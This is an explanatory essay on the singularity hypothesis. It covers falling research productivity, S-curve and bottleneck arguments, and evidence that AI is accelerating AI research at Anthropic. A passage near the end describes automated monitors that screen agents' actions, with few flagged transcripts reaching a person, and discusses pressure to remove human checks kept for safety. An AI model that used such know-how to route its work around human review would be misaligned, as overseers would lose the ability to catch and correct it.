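Huebner also offered an alternative explanation, that the human brain is close to its limit but technology is not. If so, he wrote, inventions such as artificial intelligence might raise the rate of innovation again. A burst of machine-made discoveries would contradict his curve but fit this explanation.

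### Research effort and Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoid many of these problems by measuring both progress and the effort behind it. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the percentage growth per researcher. Many models of economic growth assume that it stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain a steady growth rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption on several industries, products and firms, and found that it failed in almost all of them.

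Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is growth of about 35 per cent a year, and it stayed remarkably steady for nearly half a century. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18. The working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives these yearly rates of decline:

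| What improved | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Performance of individual US firms | about 10% |
| US economy as a whole, since the 1930s | 5.1% |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity, economists' term for the level of technology (A in the growth equation). It measures effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Since the 1930s this number has risen 23-fold, while research productivity, or growth per researcher, has fallen 41-fold. Growth slowed by less than half, so most of the fall in research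 productivity comes from the extra researchers needed to sustain growth.

Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy as well as within single products. The economy-wide decline matters because productivity could fall in each field but hold steady overall if people kept inventing new technologies as the easy improvements to old ones ran out, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Researchers spreading out over a growing number of products, with each product getting the same attention as before, would not explain the decline either, since it also appears in studies of single products. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, which the blog Nintil cites, extends the result beyond the United States.

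Bloom and colleagues use "harder to find" in a narrow sense. They measure progress in percentages, so research productivity can fall even when each researcher adds more in absolute terms. Over forty years, Moore's law multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds some 58,000 times as many transistors a year as a researcher did at the start, but research productivity falls because the percentage growth rate is the same. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

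Huebner adds his events together, whereas Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. If Huebner's events were ideas of this kind, his formula would imply that technology grew slightly faster in 2024 than in 1873. Nobody knows whether a typical event adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage to technology, and his forecast depends heavily on the answer.

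Falling research productivity might also mean that people have become worse at research, as Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) argues. High housing costs keep people out of the cities where most innovation happens, and academics compete for citations instead of trying to do useful work. By some estimates, scientists spend nearly half their time applying for grants.

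Some of this is probably true, but it seems too small to account for the whole decline. If scientists went from spending no time on grant applications to spending half their time on them, research productivity would fall by a factor of two, far less than the factor of 41. Grant applications are also unlikely to explain what happened to Moore's law, because chip companies do much of that research themselves. The stronger argument in Works in Progress is that chip density is only one route to better computing. More efficient software or a different kind of machine might bring cheaper gains than shrinking transistors further.

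### A growing demand for researchers

If research productivity falls by 5.1 per cent a year, it halves in about 13 years. To keep growth steady, research effort must double every 13 years. Suppose that 1 per cent of a country's workers do research and that its workforce has stopped growing. After 52 years, 16 per cent would have to be researchers, and after about 86 years, all of them. Better education and equipment could delay this.

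So far, societies have avoided the problem by having more people, educating them for longer and moving more of them into research. But population growth is slowing as birth rates fall, and Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, warns that the world is producing fewer potential innovators. Education also takes longer than it used to. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. He argued that they have to learn more before they can add anything new. A year of research therefore requires more years of schooling, which a society must pay for long before it sees any results.

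A rough calculation suggests that Moore's law depended heavily on this supply of researchers. The calculation assumes that research productivity depends only on chip density, and that it falls as density rises at the rate Bloom and colleagues found. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, chip density would have increased about a thousandfold in 42 years, instead of about two-millionfold. By the end, it would have been doubling every seven or eight years instead of every two. Anyone extrapolating this slower trend would have predicted a much later singularity.

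A smooth exponential curve can therefore hide a large social effort. If a war or a long depression stopped the number of researchers from growing, progress would slow in percentage terms even if no laboratories were destroyed.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades, meaning that they did less to make earlier approaches obsolete and more to build on them. Both kinds of work are useful, but a singularity that needs wholly new technologies would presumably need a good supply of disruptive ideas.

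Park, Leahey and Funk used a measure called the CD index, which tracks citations in the five years after a patent or paper appears. Let F be the number of later patents that cite a given patent but none of its predecessors, meaning the older patents that it cites itself. B is the number that cite both the patent and its predecessors, and R the number that cite only the predecessors. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

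The index runs from −1, for a completely consolidating patent, to 1, for a completely disruptive one. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is 4/10, or 0.4.

The measure is inaccurate when a database lacks the predecessors. In the same example, the two patents in B would appear to cite only the new patent and would move into F, while the two in R would drop out of the count. The index would rise to 8/8, or 1.

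*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2026; first released in 2023) found that this had happened on a large scale. Park and his co-authors had left out all citations to patents from before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all between 1958 and 1974, so their data recorded it as citing none. Patents from the 1990s and later mostly cite newer work, so the cut-off affected them much less.

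When Macher and colleagues followed the original method, the average CD index of patents fell from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. When they restored the citations that the cut-off had excluded, it fell only from 0.09 to 0.05, so the cut-off accounts for 88 per cent of the apparent decline. They also moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996, and each time a new steep drop appeared just after the new date. This is convincing evidence that the method caused most of the measured decline for patents. It doesn't cover scientific papers, for which Park and colleagues used data going back to 1945.

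Wu, Wu and colleagues tried to settle the wider question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (February 2026). They searched 1,587 works that cite any of four leading papers on the subject and kept the 105 with evidence on trends over time. The large majority report a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations. Bowen and colleagues, for instance, analysed the text of US patents, so missing citations can't explain their finding that the patents' disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

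The inventory is less independent than its size suggests. Its five authors include Park, Leahey and Funk. Twenty of the studies draw on a single database, Microsoft Academic Graph, so any fault in it could affect all twenty. The inventory's synthesis cites Macher and colleagues for a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, but omits the 88 per cent figure.

The inventory gives more space to a critique by Holst and colleagues, who argued that the decline in papers' disruptiveness comes from papers with no recorded references. According to the inventory, Park and his co-authors reanalysed the critics' data and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This is one side's account of the exchange. A separate study by Petersen and colleagues found no real trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors, although the inventory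 objects that most of the decline came before 1995.

Some fields go against the trend. Papers on fetal surgery have become more disruptive, as have papers on AI since 2014. But AI patents became less disruptive in nearly every category over the two decades to 2020. Overall, the evidence for a decline is fairly good for papers and much weaker for patents.

Even a real decline in average disruptiveness may not mean fewer breakthroughs. Li and colleagues examined 41 million papers and found that the disruptive share fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Macher and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980. Most of the growth in science has been in work that extends existing knowledge.

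## The argument that improving today's technology will not be enough

A society can offset falling research productivity for a while by hiring more researchers. Many critics of the singularity hypothesis expect an obstacle that is harder to overcome. They think every technology can be improved only so far, and that today's technologies will reach their limits long before they could bring about a singularity. Their argument has four steps.

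1. Every technology improves along an S-curve and then levels off.
2. Today's technologies will level off before they can produce a singularity.
3. A singularity therefore requires a new kind of technology.
4. Nothing guarantees that a new kind will arrive in time.

Under this conclusion, a singularity is still possible, but people cannot reach it by refining the technology they already have. "In time" could mean before the old technology stops improving, or before the society that might invent a new one can no longer pay for research.

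Most of the dispute is about step 2. Someone can accept that the power of computer chips will level off and still expect it to level off far above what a singularity needs.

### Modis's ceiling

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural process that grows exponentially eventually proves to follow an S-curve. Modis (2006) points out in *The Singularity Myth* that a good exponential fit doesn't count against this, because the early part of an S-curve fits an exponential too.

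The formula for an S-curve makes the problem precise. If the ceiling is M and the early growth rate is r, the curve is

N = M / (1 + e^(−rt)).

Early on, a technology's level N resembles the exponential M e^(rt), where M is its ceiling. The ratio of N to that exponential is 1 − N/M, so a technology at 5 per cent of its ceiling is only 5 per cent below the exponential, and its growth rate has also fallen by only 5 per cent. Noise in real data usually hides so small a gap, even though the technology can improve at most another twentyfold.

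Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, tries to estimate how much growth is left. He places the "knee" of the curve, where growth begins to look explosive, no higher than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling. The ceiling is then about eight times the level at the knee, a factor he rounds to one order of magnitude. If the technology had been doubling every two years, it would pass half its ceiling about five and a half years after the knee and 90 per cent after about twelve. An eightfold gain would fall far short of the hundredfold or thousandfold gains that defenders of the hypothesis have in mind.

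The weak point in this argument is the knee of the curve. A true exponential doesn't have one, and Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium points out that whenever someone plots an exponential, it seems to explode at about the present moment. According to figures in Thorstad, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972. Anyone who had put the knee there would have predicted a ceiling of about 27,000 transistors, but by 2022 the best circuits had 114 billion.

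Growth in a finite world must stop somewhere, so step 1 is hard to deny in its general form. But growth can stop abruptly. A physics page from West Texas A&M University (2013) gives the example of a bridge swaying at its natural frequency, whose swings grow exponentially until it shatters. Step 2 also requires knowing how high the limit is, which none of this establishes.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

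Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that when one approaches its limit, researchers turn to a successor that begins its own S-curve from a higher level. He says computing has already gone from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, with its power growing exponentially throughout. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

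Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but says periods of slow growth separate them. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how long each wave takes. The table shows when each wave would be complete, in years from the start, if every new technology improved performance tenfold.

| Length of each wave | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 years | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | Exponential, 12% a year |
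| Half as long as the one before | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 38.8 | Infinite in year 40 |
| Halving, but never below 5 years | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | Exponential, 58% a year |
| Half as long again as the one before | 20 | 50 | 95 | 163 | 264 | Ever slower growth |

A chain of S-curves therefore supports a singularity only if the waves keep getting shorter or bigger, and only shorter waves can make performance infinite at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord proves a general version of this for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time that AI systems need to produce their improved successors the generation time. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the improvements add up to infinity. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero. If every round required a new chip factory, and a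 factory took at least a year to build, no improvement in design could make capability infinite at a finite date. Growth could still be fast enough to depart from historical trends, as in the third row of the table.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) tested whether the waves are getting closer together, using a list of milestones in the history of the universe and of humanity. An exponential trend would have put new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. His S-curve puts the next at around 2033. Somebody else might well have counted one of the advances in machine learning during those years as a milestone. Modis also suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Believers in a singularity expect much the same achievements, so such a cluster would not show which side was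 right.

Kurzweil's examples show that successor technologies can arrive in time, but he chose computing because its successors had done so. Airliners are a less encouraging case. Jets replaced propellers, but supersonic aircraft proved too costly and noisy to replace ordinary jets, and passengers now travel at about the same speed as in the 1960s.

### An Internet that uses all the world's electricity

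Rafael Lahoz-Beltra, a biomathematician in Madrid, takes over Modis's S-curves and looks for the limit that would bend them. He finds it in electricity. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, argues that a singularity is impossible with current technology because the Internet would consume all the world's electric power first. ("Noosphere" is an old word for the sphere of human thought, which he identifies with the Internet.)

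He starts from an estimate that the Internet and other information technology used 2 per cent of the world's electricity, roughly the output of 30 nuclear power stations. He predicts that by 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity, the Internet would need 990 stations, or 66 per cent of the world's electricity. By 2062 it would need 1,500 stations, or all of the world's electricity.

The arithmetic doesn't support these dates. They fit a straight line, with the Internet's share rising by two percentage points a year from 2013, but Lahoz-Beltra describes the growth as exponential and gives three different rates for it.

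| How the Internet grows | Time for its share to go from 2% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Data double every two years (in his assumptions) | 11 years |
| Knowledge doubles every 12 months (in his introduction) | 6 years |
| Growth rate of 2 a year (in his computer code), which means doubling about every four months | 2 years |
| Share rises by two points a year (implied by his dates) | 49 years |

The first three rows assume that electricity use grows in step with data. If it does, and data double every two years, the Internet should have been using all the world's power by about 2024. Electricity use can grow more slowly than data only if computers become more efficient. His figure for the data stored in 2045 matches one doubling a year, which would multiply the data about four-billionfold while electricity use rose only 33-fold. Each byte would then need about 130 million times less power, so a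 calculation meant to show the limits of current technology assumes an enormous improvement in it.

Actual consumption has stayed far below both paths. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their use had been growing by about 12 per cent a year. At that rate, they would use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2025, still under 2 per cent of the world's electricity, whereas Lahoz-Beltra's straight-line projection gives 26 per cent. The comparison is rough because his 2 per cent figure covered more than data centres, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

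Energy could still become a limit. If data centres kept growing by 12 per cent a year and total electricity supply by 3 per cent, data centres would use all of it in about 50 years. Like his, this is an extrapolation, and rising prices would lead people to build more power stations or use fewer computers long before then. Lahoz-Beltra himself sketches a model in which the Internet adjusts to the supply. It uses ecologists' predator-prey equations, with the Internet as predator and electricity as prey, and the two rise and fall in cycles.

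More basically, he never works out how much electricity a singularity would need, so nobody can tell whether the power would run out before or after it. He thinks a singularity could still come after a change of technology, and proposes computers that store knowledge in DNA. His essay is therefore an example of steps 3 and 4, with an unsuccessful attempt to prove step 2.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

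Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of self-improving machines could grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity. He doesn't fit a curve to any technology.

His first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks growth that continues until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice would be so unusual that we should consider it improbable until someone gives strong arguments for it.

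He then argues that research is getting harder. Besides Moore's law, he cites drug development, where the number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are as hard for a machine to catch as for a person. He concedes that machines would have one advantage, since they can hold far more knowledge than a human researcher.

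Bottlenecks also limit what improvement can achieve. If engineers can speed up without limit the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, but not the rest, the whole program will run at most ten times faster. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) gives the example of devices that send signals directly from a person's brain to a computer. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts expected it to match speech by 2020. But they ignored the intense concentration a user needed to send each bit, which better electronics alone would not reduce.

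Thorstad's next reason is that transistors are approaching physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more transistors into a circuit produces more heat. New factories also cost billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around such limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

Thorstad's last reason is that computers don't become more intelligent in proportion to their speed. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each, computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly. He also notes that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and finds it hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly distinguishes an explosion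 of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and considers whether intelligence has an upper bound.

The survey is less damaging than it looks, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players receive Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a player gains 400 points twice, the rating has risen linearly, but the player's odds against the same opponent have improved a hundredfold. Nobody knows whether ratings or odds are closer to a measure of intelligence.

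Thorstad invites defenders to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since measured the length of task that a system completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a doubling about every five months, and a later correction of up to 20 per cent to recent values hardly changes it. This measure meets Thorstad's request, although the tasks are mostly software tasks and completing longer tasks is not the same as having greater general intelligence.

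### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defends the hypothesis with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent systems, and by a proportionate amount. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. As evidence, Chalmers argues that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important.

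Thorstad replies that one episode from the beginning of computing can't show that the pattern continues through many rounds, because early researchers still have the easy discoveries to make. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with talent for design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to invent a computer. Both replies are convincing, since the thesis contains the word "always" and rests on one example.

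Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose a machine does its own design work, so its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time.

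To justify his assumption that recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) falls, Bostrom supposes that systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going. He adds that more hardware is not the same as more intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that, if so, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

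This conclusion doesn't follow for chips, because recalcitrance concerns absolute gains, and each researcher was adding far more transistors a year at the end of the period than at the start. In the growth equation, φ is about 0.8, and if research effort rises in proportion to the technology, p is about 1.8. Bostrom's assumptions give p = 2. Growth runs away in both cases because p is above 1.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he separates hardware from intelligence, but his conclusion holds only if large gains in hardware produce much smaller gains in intelligence. A two-millionfold gain in hardware made the next doubling 18 times harder. If the same gain makes a machine more than 18 times as good at designing hardware, its ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problem, and the result is runaway growth. Nobody has a scale for measuring whether the improvement is that large.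 The calculation also leaves out the bottlenecks, above all the time needed to build each new generation of chips, and these are now the strongest part of Thorstad's case.

His other objections to Bostrom are stronger. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a machine might suddenly improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has everything in that library, and the benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight into software could produce superintelligence. This is possible, but Thorstad finds no evidence that it is likely.

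### A weaker hypothesis, and who has to prove it

Davidson and a co-author answer Thorstad and other philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it, faces less serious objections and should worry people concerned with AI safety nearly as much. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar view, rating the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

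Davidson and his co-author also give a mathematical model, in which the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This ratio is λ/(1−φ) in the growth equation. If AI systems do the research, and their number grows in step with software efficiency, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1. The ratio was 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, but the figures above imply about 5 for chips. Erdil's estimate for software that solves a kind of planning problem called linear programming has a 90 per cent range from 0.82 to 2.42. Progress could therefore either accelerate or slow down, and AI software may differ from linear programming. The ratio would also be lower if thousands of copies of the same AI system tended to have the same ideas.

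*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies to six arguments that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had made against a singularity. Walsh accepted that AI might surpass human intelligence and doubted only that runaway growth would follow. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year earlier, but after weighing them against the opposing evidence, he leaned towards expecting a singularity.

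Thorstad puts the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity hypothesis, and he is right to do so for the version he attacks. That version requires intelligence to keep growing through many rounds of self-improvement, and the history of population shows how easily a feedback loop can stop. A trend that has lasted so far is weak evidence for growth a thousand times beyond anything observed.

But critics who say that existing technology cannot produce a singularity also have to support their claim, by showing how high the ceiling is and how much capability a singularity requires. Modis's estimate of the ceiling depends on where he puts the knee, and Lahoz-Beltra doesn't estimate the requirement. The four-step argument is therefore a good reason not to count on refinements alone to produce a singularity, but it is far from proving that they can't. The claim that software could go through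 a burst of rapid progress requires much less evidence, because such a burst could use existing chips and power stations.

### Whether language models will level off

The current argument concerns large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of writing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, doesn't think these models can reach human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine must learn to predict the consequences of its actions before it can plan as people and animals do.

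LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a system writes its answer step by step and has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps and almost no chance of getting through 1,000. Any system of this kind would therefore fail at long enough tasks. But the argument assumes that the error rate stays fixed and that the system can't correct itself, and at least one of these assumptions appears to be false. By METR's figures, GPT-5 can manage tasks some sixty times longer than GPT-4 could, so it must make far fewer fatal mistakes per minute of work or repair more of them.

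The ARC-AGI-3 test bears more directly on LeCun's complaint about learning from text. It puts an AI system into small games without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

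A critic who had cited the March score as evidence of a ceiling would have been wrong within six months. The two September scores show how much people can gain by improving the software around a model. Whether this refutes LeCun depends on what counts as a new kind of technology. Developers now train language models further by trial and error, and connect them to tools and external memory. If the result is still a language model, the ceiling is higher than he thought. He could instead say that it is something new, but then the same companies produced it within a few years, which makes step 4 much weaker.

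The scores don't show that the rise will continue. Scores on any test marked out of 100 have to level off at the top, so they will follow an S-curve even if the underlying ability doesn't. Small games on a screen also leave out most of the physical world, and the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A machine with a full score would match people at these games, but the test could not measure whether it was a thousand times better.

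## What happens when AI does the research, and what it still needs

Falling birth rates broke the feedback loop in which extra output fed more people, who then made more inventions. AI could restore the loop if machines can do the work of researchers. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI systems, so it gets more research labour without waiting for children to grow up and finish their studies.

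### Research labour that money can buy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast this supply of labour could grow. Human research effort worldwide rises by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI systems reached the level of human researchers and existing trends continued, their total research effort would rise about 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power companies use to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a given amount of it can run about ten times as many systems of the same ability as it could a year earlier.

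Suppose AI systems start out doing 1 per cent as much research as people do, and this ratio grows 25-fold each year. They would do 25 per cent as much as people after one year and more than six times as much after two. Total research effort would rise by less than a third in the first year and more than fivefold in the second, so the change could look minor until shortly before it became very large.

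Most of this growth requires new chips. The tenfold gain in efficiency comes partly from better algorithms, which improve about threefold a year, and partly from training runs that use about 4.5 times as much computation each year. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing, a gain of roughly threefold a year would remain. Even that might not last, because researchers need chips to test their algorithms.

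The estimates date from March 2025, and they apply only to AI systems that can replace a human researcher completely. Today's systems can't.

### From assistance to full automation

People are handing research over to AI in stages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale for this from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved.

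In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the post, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, which corresponds to level 4, up from below 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

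All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic derived the automation levels from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The figures also measure who does the work, not how fast or how well it gets done.

Outside evidence on quality is thinner and less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but AI has progressed much faster on research tasks with a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper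 and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI also concluded in October 2026 that AI couldn't yet automate AI research. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent figure, because a system can do most of the work on a task and still need a person to choose the task and notice when the answer is wrong.

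### How one slow step limits the whole

Thorstad points out that a program can't run much faster than its slowest steps allow. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which also applies to research. If a share s of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times faster. The table shows the result for several values.

| Share of work that keeps its old speed | Rest is 2 times faster | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest takes no time |
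|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 10.0 | no limit |

If half the work still takes as long as before, it makes little difference whether AI does the other half ten times faster or instantly. Removing the last 1 per cent of slow work could matter more than all the automation before it. Progress may therefore seem disappointing while people still do part of the work, then speed up sharply when machines take over the rest.

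The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Companies can remove such a bottleneck by letting machines check one another, as Anthropic already does on a large scale. According to Mint, one automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which only about 50 reach a person.

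Growiec and Prettner argue that keeping people involved in decisions would prevent a singularity, but they don't expect this to last, because rivals who hand decisions to machines would gain an advantage. If they are right, people will have to resist that competitive pressure to preserve any slow step they keep for safety.

Physical work is harder for AI to take over. Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026 (ITHome, *Anthropic reveals what scientists use Claude for*). Collecting data takes up 28.6 per cent of researchers' working time but accounted for only 11.5 per cent of the sessions. If AI did everything else instantly and data collection stayed as slow as it is now, science would go about 3.5 times as fast. Low use today doesn't show that AI can't help with data collection, and robots might speed it up, but researchers running a drug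 trial still have to wait to see whether patients recover.

AI research involves little physical work apart from building chips and data centres, so AI could carry out the whole research loop there long before it could in medicine. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a narrow acceleration, in which AI systems would improve rapidly at designing algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and other easily checked work, while the rest of the economy grew hardly any faster.

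### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Until November 2026, outsiders had very little evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

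METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, although with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR itself pointed out weaknesses in the comparison. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

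A change in the type of model might also have caused some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, during METR's comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025, so their arrival can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

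The result also relies on models that the public can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise steady pace. The case for a lasting acceleration comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

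METR's estimate is still better evidence than the company's own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had warned against this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). It said that readers could learn little about the level of risk from a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

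Even so, the polls could be consistent with the benchmark result. By Amdahl's law, staff could be 12 times as fast at their own tasks and the company only 1.9 times as fast overall if about 48 per cent of the process still ran at its old speed. Waiting for experiments to finish might account for much of that 48 per cent.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, but found no sustained doubling. By early November, the company said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

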